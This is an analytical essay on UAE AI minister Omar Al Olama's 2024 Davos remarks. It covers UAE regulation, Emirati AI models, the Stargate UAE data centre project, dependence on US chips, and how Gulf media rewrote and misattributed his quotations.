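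He also chose his examples in hindsight, knowing that social media had gone badly and the printing press had gone well. An official in 1954 could have picked comic books, which so many Americans believed were corrupting children that the Senate held hearings. Social media is good evidence that governments can be slow, but we can't learn much from it about whether a particular AI rule is wise.

### What the UAE has done

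In June 2026, the UAE cabinet barred children under 15 from having social media accounts. Parents can't consent to an exception, according to Latham & Watkins' *UAE's Restrictions on Children's Access to Social Media* (2026). Fifteen-year-olds can have accounts, but platforms must restrict risky features such as open live streaming and intensive algorithmic recommendation, or add protections. Platforms can't simply accept the age a child gives and must check it, for example with identity documents or AI that estimates age. They have until 30 June 2027 to comply, and regulators can fine or block those that don't. The rules cover every social media platform available in the UAE or aimed at users there.

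Saseendran reports in *UAE bans social media for children under the age of 15* that the government presented the measure as part of its "proactive approach". By Al Olama's own dating, it came at least 18 years after the problem began. The UAE was the first Arab country to set such a limit, but Australia's ban for under-16s had taken effect six months earlier. The UAE's measure is, like the sultan's, a ban, though a much narrower one.

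The UAE was quicker to regulate what people said on social media. Its 2012 cybercrime law made it a crime to damage the state's reputation online, and in 2018 a court sentenced the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison over his posts. Early boundaries can protect a government instead of its citizens, and laws like this one make it harder for journalists to do the job that Al Olama gave them.

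The UAE still had no general AI law when Al Tamimi & Company, a law firm in the region, reviewed the country's rules after a government announcement in June 2026. The firm says AI is covered by existing law on cybercrime, other crimes, civil liability and personal data. The UAE's AI charter of June 2024 isn't binding, according to Captain Compliance, which sells compliance software. A few narrower rules are binding. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial laws, has had rules since September 2023 for AI systems that process personal data, and Dubai licenses driverless cars.

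Al Olama may soon be able to set some boundaries himself. On 14 June 2026 the UAE announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, to be led by whoever holds his ministerial post. The authority will propose legislation, issue standards and push federal bodies to comply, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Al Tamimi & Company says it isn't clear whether the authority will be able to make or enforce rules itself.

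According to Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026), he told CNBC in October 2026 that the UAE already had proactive regulations that didn't restrict innovation, and that no other country had anything like them. The newspaper's account gives no example of these regulations. He also objected to AI companies calling themselves "labs", because it makes them sound like non-profits with no responsibilities, and said the debate should be about holding them accountable.

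The UAE can change its laws quickly, but it has been slow to implement its data protection law, one of the most relevant to AI companies. Al Hammadi said in Davos in January 2026 that the country had changed 90% of its laws in four years. The data protection law came into force in January 2022, yet by June 2026 the government still hadn't issued the detailed regulations needed to apply it. Morgan Lewis reports that no regulator was clearly responsible for enforcing it against private companies either.

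## What did he say the UAE wanted from AI, and how was he reported?

On the Davos panel of 16 January 2024, Al Olama said the UAE wanted AI of its own so that it wouldn't depend entirely on foreign companies. Sixteen months later the country announced a far bigger project, which American companies will operate using American chips. Gulf media mostly reported his enthusiasm and left out his warning of a catastrophe.

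### Why not just use OpenAI?

Minton Beddoes, the moderator, asked why the UAE needed its own AI when it could go to OpenAI. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Al Olama replied that the UAE already worked with OpenAI and IBM, but that a country that gets "100%" of its technology from such companies always depends on them. This is a modest claim, since it leaves room for a country to buy most of its AI abroad. He added that its own capabilities would give the UAE something to offer its partners.

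He also saw AI as a chance for a smaller state to "leapfrog", because it scales up a country's brainpower. But it does the same for other countries. If AI doubles what every engineer can do, a country with a hundred times as many engineers still has a hundred times the output. A small country narrows the gap only if it adopts AI faster or uses it better.

Al Olama said the UAE had cutting-edge infrastructure and rules that let it move faster than countries with more bureaucracy. Senator Rounds agreed, calling the UAE's work "phenomenal" and saying the US couldn't do the same. The UAE can move faster partly because it has no elected legislature that can block the government, which also makes bad decisions harder to stop.

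He also argued that the UAE's data is unusual because people of 200 nationalities live close together in its cities, and that this could help it build AI for the whole world, especially in healthcare. The argument has some merit, because medical AI often works worse for groups that its training data leaves out. But migrants to the UAE aren't a random sample of the countries they come from. They are mostly of working age, men heavily outnumber women, and applicants for residence visas have to pass a medical test. A hospital in Dubai may therefore have a lot of data on 35-year-old Indian men and very little on elderly Indian women.

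He said, in a play on words, that those who embrace AI will be "complete", those who are late will be "finished", and those who reject it will be "completely finished". Minton Beddoes asked whether ChatGPT had written this, and he said it was his own, though it closely follows an old internet joke about marriage. Later in the session he recalled a Davos panel that had told people they were "finished" if they didn't learn to code. He said ChatGPT could now do the coding for them, but he didn't seem to notice that this was a reason to doubt his own prediction.

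### Officials, text messages and schools

WAM's report of the panel, published in Aletihad as *AI is driving force, engine for future* (2024), also gives Al Olama's figure of more than 400 officials trained with Oxford, but this isn't independent confirmation. Neither he nor WAM gave evidence that the graduates now make better decisions.

He said more than 180,000 people had responded to the yearly text message by writing a line of code and starting to learn. That was fewer than one in fifty of the UAE's roughly 10 million residents. WAM put the number at "more than 100,000". Both figures could be true if WAM was counting a single year, but neither measures how many people learned anything beyond the first line.

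He said schools taught coding from grade five and AI from grade nine. WAM mentioned the lessons but not the grades. Most children in the UAE go to private schools, many of which follow British, Indian or American curricula, so it is unclear how many pupils he was describing. The grades are also out of date, since the government announced in May 2025 that public schools would teach AI from kindergarten to grade 12.

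### Falcon and the other Emirati models

Falcon was the best evidence for his case in January 2024. Its largest version, Falcon 180B, had topped a well-known ranking of downloadable models when the Technology Innovation Institute released it in September 2023. But the institute had trained it on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips and mostly text from the public web, so the unusual data and fast infrastructure that Al Olama described contributed little to the model.

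The institute's later Falcon models were much smaller. The largest model in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series had 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), down from 180 billion in an earlier model. Smaller models cost less to run and can be very useful, but these weren't an attempt to catch up with the strongest American systems.

In January 2026 Al Olama said the UAE was exporting models to countries that couldn't build their own. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* gives Jais and K2 Think as examples, but not Falcon. Jais is an Arabic and English model from a unit of the Abu Dhabi company G42. K2 Think is a reasoning model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which built the first version on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and only later switched to a base model of its own.

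No recent independent ranking of these models has turned up, so it is hard to say exactly where they stand in late 2026. Al Olama's pitch suggests that he doesn't expect them to lead. He predicted that a few models would dominate the world and offered the UAE as a partner for countries that wanted "sovereign options", meaning models they could adapt and control themselves. That could be valuable to a country whose language the big companies neglect. But a country that switches from an American supplier to an Emirati one will still depend on a foreign supplier unless it can download the model and run it alone.

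### Stargate UAE

The UAE's biggest AI commitment is now to data centres. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE and the US unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce called it the largest such deployment outside the US in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that, at full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

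Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt. G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia is supplying the chips, according to the announcement on the UAE president's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). The partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

Al Olama said in January 2026 that the project would cost more than $30 billion, up from a forecast of about $20 billion the previous spring. Cabral reports this as the cost of a 5-gigawatt Stargate, but it is almost certainly the cost of the first gigawatt alone. Even for that, $30 billion looks low and may leave out some of the chips, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of one gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion in 2025.

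A month earlier he had said the UAE wanted to be the "world's factory of intelligence", producing 60 trillion tokens, or about 60% of the world's output. Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Cabral, in *UAE to produce 60 trillion AI tokens*, reports that he gave no deadline. The article also doesn't give a period for the 60 trillion, so the figure is hard to interpret. He probably meant 60 trillion a day, since Google alone was processing about 43 trillion a day in October 2025. The world's output has been growing fast, so by the time the UAE can produce that many tokens, they will probably be much less than 60% of the total.

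The returns he cited were much smaller. He said AI had saved about 500 million dirhams ($136 million) in energy production, which he had recommended in Davos as one of the first uses for AI. The state oil company, ADNOC, had claimed $500 million in value from AI for 2023 alone, so either the two figures measure different things or one of them is in the wrong currency.

After American and Israeli airstrikes in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April, its armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six anonymous sources, said that by September officials were planning to spread most of the 5-gigawatt campus across the country and were considering putting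 parts of it underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was going to plan.

Al Olama, who had presented infrastructure purely as an advantage in Davos, confirmed part of this change himself that month. He told a Salesforce conference in San Francisco that data centres were now targets and "more important than bridges", and that the UAE would change its requirements for them and stop promoting their locations, as Stan (2026) reports in *UAE minister*. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told him on stage that the company had lost both of its Emirati data centres on the war's first day.

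The first phase of Stargate UAE, 200 megawatts or 4% of the planned campus, seems to be running slightly late. In December 2025 the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala expected builders to finish it in the third quarter of 2026. By June the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A company press release of 17 November, carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), still described it as due this year. No report that it was running had turned up by early December.

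### Is the UAE less dependent now?

The UAE could not have built Stargate without US permission. In October 2023, three months before the panel, the US had extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East, including the UAE. During the session, a senator sitting next to Al Olama defended such restrictions, arguing that they kept the US a few months ahead. But when Al Olama talked about dependence, he named only companies, although a government can cut off all its companies' exports at once.

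*The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows how far the country went to get the chips. Four researchers visited for CSIS in late 2024 and interviewed senior officials, partly through meetings the UAE embassy had suggested. One government strategist told them, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S." G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. In June 2024, five months after warning in Davos against relying on others, Al Olama had predicted "complete alignment" with the US on AI.

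The researchers weren't sure that the break with China was real. G42's Chinese investments had reportedly moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund under the same national security adviser, and the state telecoms company e& still worked with Huawei. If the UAE was quietly preserving its ability to work with China, it was more independent than it admitted, but that would also give Washington a reason to stop the chip shipments.

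The best defence of Al Olama's argument is that foreign technology companies can also depend on the UAE. OpenAI and Oracle need power and places to build, and the UAE has energy, money and a government that approves projects quickly. Once their equipment is in Abu Dhabi, they have something to lose there. The country's own models also help a little, because nobody abroad can switch off a copy of Falcon running on an Emirati computer.

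Still, the two sides don't have equal power. OpenAI can build in other countries, whereas the UAE has no comparable chip supplier it can use without upsetting Washington. Al Olama came close to admitting this in December 2025, when he said the plan was certain "as long as our partners work with us" and the UAE got what it needed in time. The country has become a more important customer and host since 2024, but it probably depends more on the US than it did when he made the case for having its own AI.

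### What the press kept and what it left out

Several outlets carried WAM's report of the panel. Khaleej Times and Aletihad printed almost the same words, so they count as one source. Arab News had its own account, with direct quotations. Fast Company Middle East's *WEF 2024* (2024) combined material that appears in both accounts.

| Report | Headline or opening claim | What it quoted from him | His warning of a catastrophe |
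|---|---|---|---|
| Aletihad (WAM) | AI is the "driving force" and "engine for future" | Nothing directly | Missing; mentions "negatives of technology that may occur over time" |
| Khaleej Times (WAM's text) | Opens with the same claim | Nothing directly | Missing; same wording as WAM |
| Arab News | "UAE leading world in AI implementation" | The "complete" and "finished" line; the 200 nationalities | Missing |
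| Fast Company Middle East | UAE minister warns businesses to "embrace AI or face extinction" | The same two passages | Missing; mentions "potential downsides" |

His warning seems to have become milder with each rewrite. On the panel, he said it was "only a matter of time before we have a catastrophe". WAM wrote that technology has negatives that "may occur over time", and Fast Company Middle East reduced these to "potential downsides". Its headline kept the idea of extinction but applied it to businesses that don't use AI. He had not singled out businesses, and the file name of the article's picture still contains "nations" instead of "businesses".

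WAM's headline is doubtful. The transcript contains nothing like the statement that the growth of the AI market shows AI is the engine of the future, or the statement that the UAE's leaders had understood these technologies for more than two decades. WAM may have worked partly from remarks Al Olama's office prepared before the session. Its account of his 2026 UN speech also contained a line that isn't in the transcript of that speech. WAM also left Senator Rounds, who spoke first, off its list of panellists.

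Arab News was closer to the event but careless with quotations. It reported that Krishna, IBM's chief executive, forecast $4 trillion in revenue for the industry, when he had said $4 trillion in annual productivity. It then quoted an unnamed "he" as saying that governments can learn from the UAE and that "we want to deploy AI in oil and gas". The paragraph before is about Krishna, so Fast Company Middle East attributed the quotation to him. The quotation does not appear in the transcript, but the plan for oil and gas is plainly Al Olama's, and Krishna had no reason to say "we" about it.

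### Did he say the UAE leads the world?

Arab News reported that Al Olama told the Forum the UAE was leading the world in AI technology and implementation, but he probably didn't say this. Arab News didn't put the words in quotation marks, and the transcript has no such statement. Finance Middle East made a similar claim in its headline, *UAE leads the way on AI implementation*.

The closest he came to the headline's claim was saying that the UAE could deploy AI "much faster than others". That boast was about speed and doesn't mean the UAE is ahead. He was more modest when Rounds praised the UAE's programmes. He compared the country to a single American state, said the US couldn't simply imitate it, and suggested that the two could learn from each other. Sweet, the head of Accenture, did say that others could learn from the UAE about education, so the headline may partly reflect the compliments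 he received.

He may have made the claim in an interview that day, but Arab News presented it as part of what he told the Forum. Without a recording, there isn't enough evidence to quote it as his.

### Why the side event has two titles

WAM's title, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Global Service", is probably GZERO Media's "Making AI Work for the World" translated into Arabic and then back into English. A natural Arabic version would mean roughly "harnessing AI technologies to serve the world", which is close to WAM's English.

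Other WAM stories show signs of the same process. Al Jundi's *Artificial Intelligence is a Driving Force and Catalyst for the Future* is a version of the report on the official panel, but it replaces "engine" with "catalyst" and starts the session's title with "Is".

This affects his quotations as well. Aletihad's report of the side event quotes him as saying that "our proactiveness today" is crucial to a promising future. TRENDS MENA's *Global leaders need digital skills for AI management* quotes the phrase as "our proactive stance", and he can't have said both. Neither report includes his blunter remark about "ignorance", which GZERO Media quotes.
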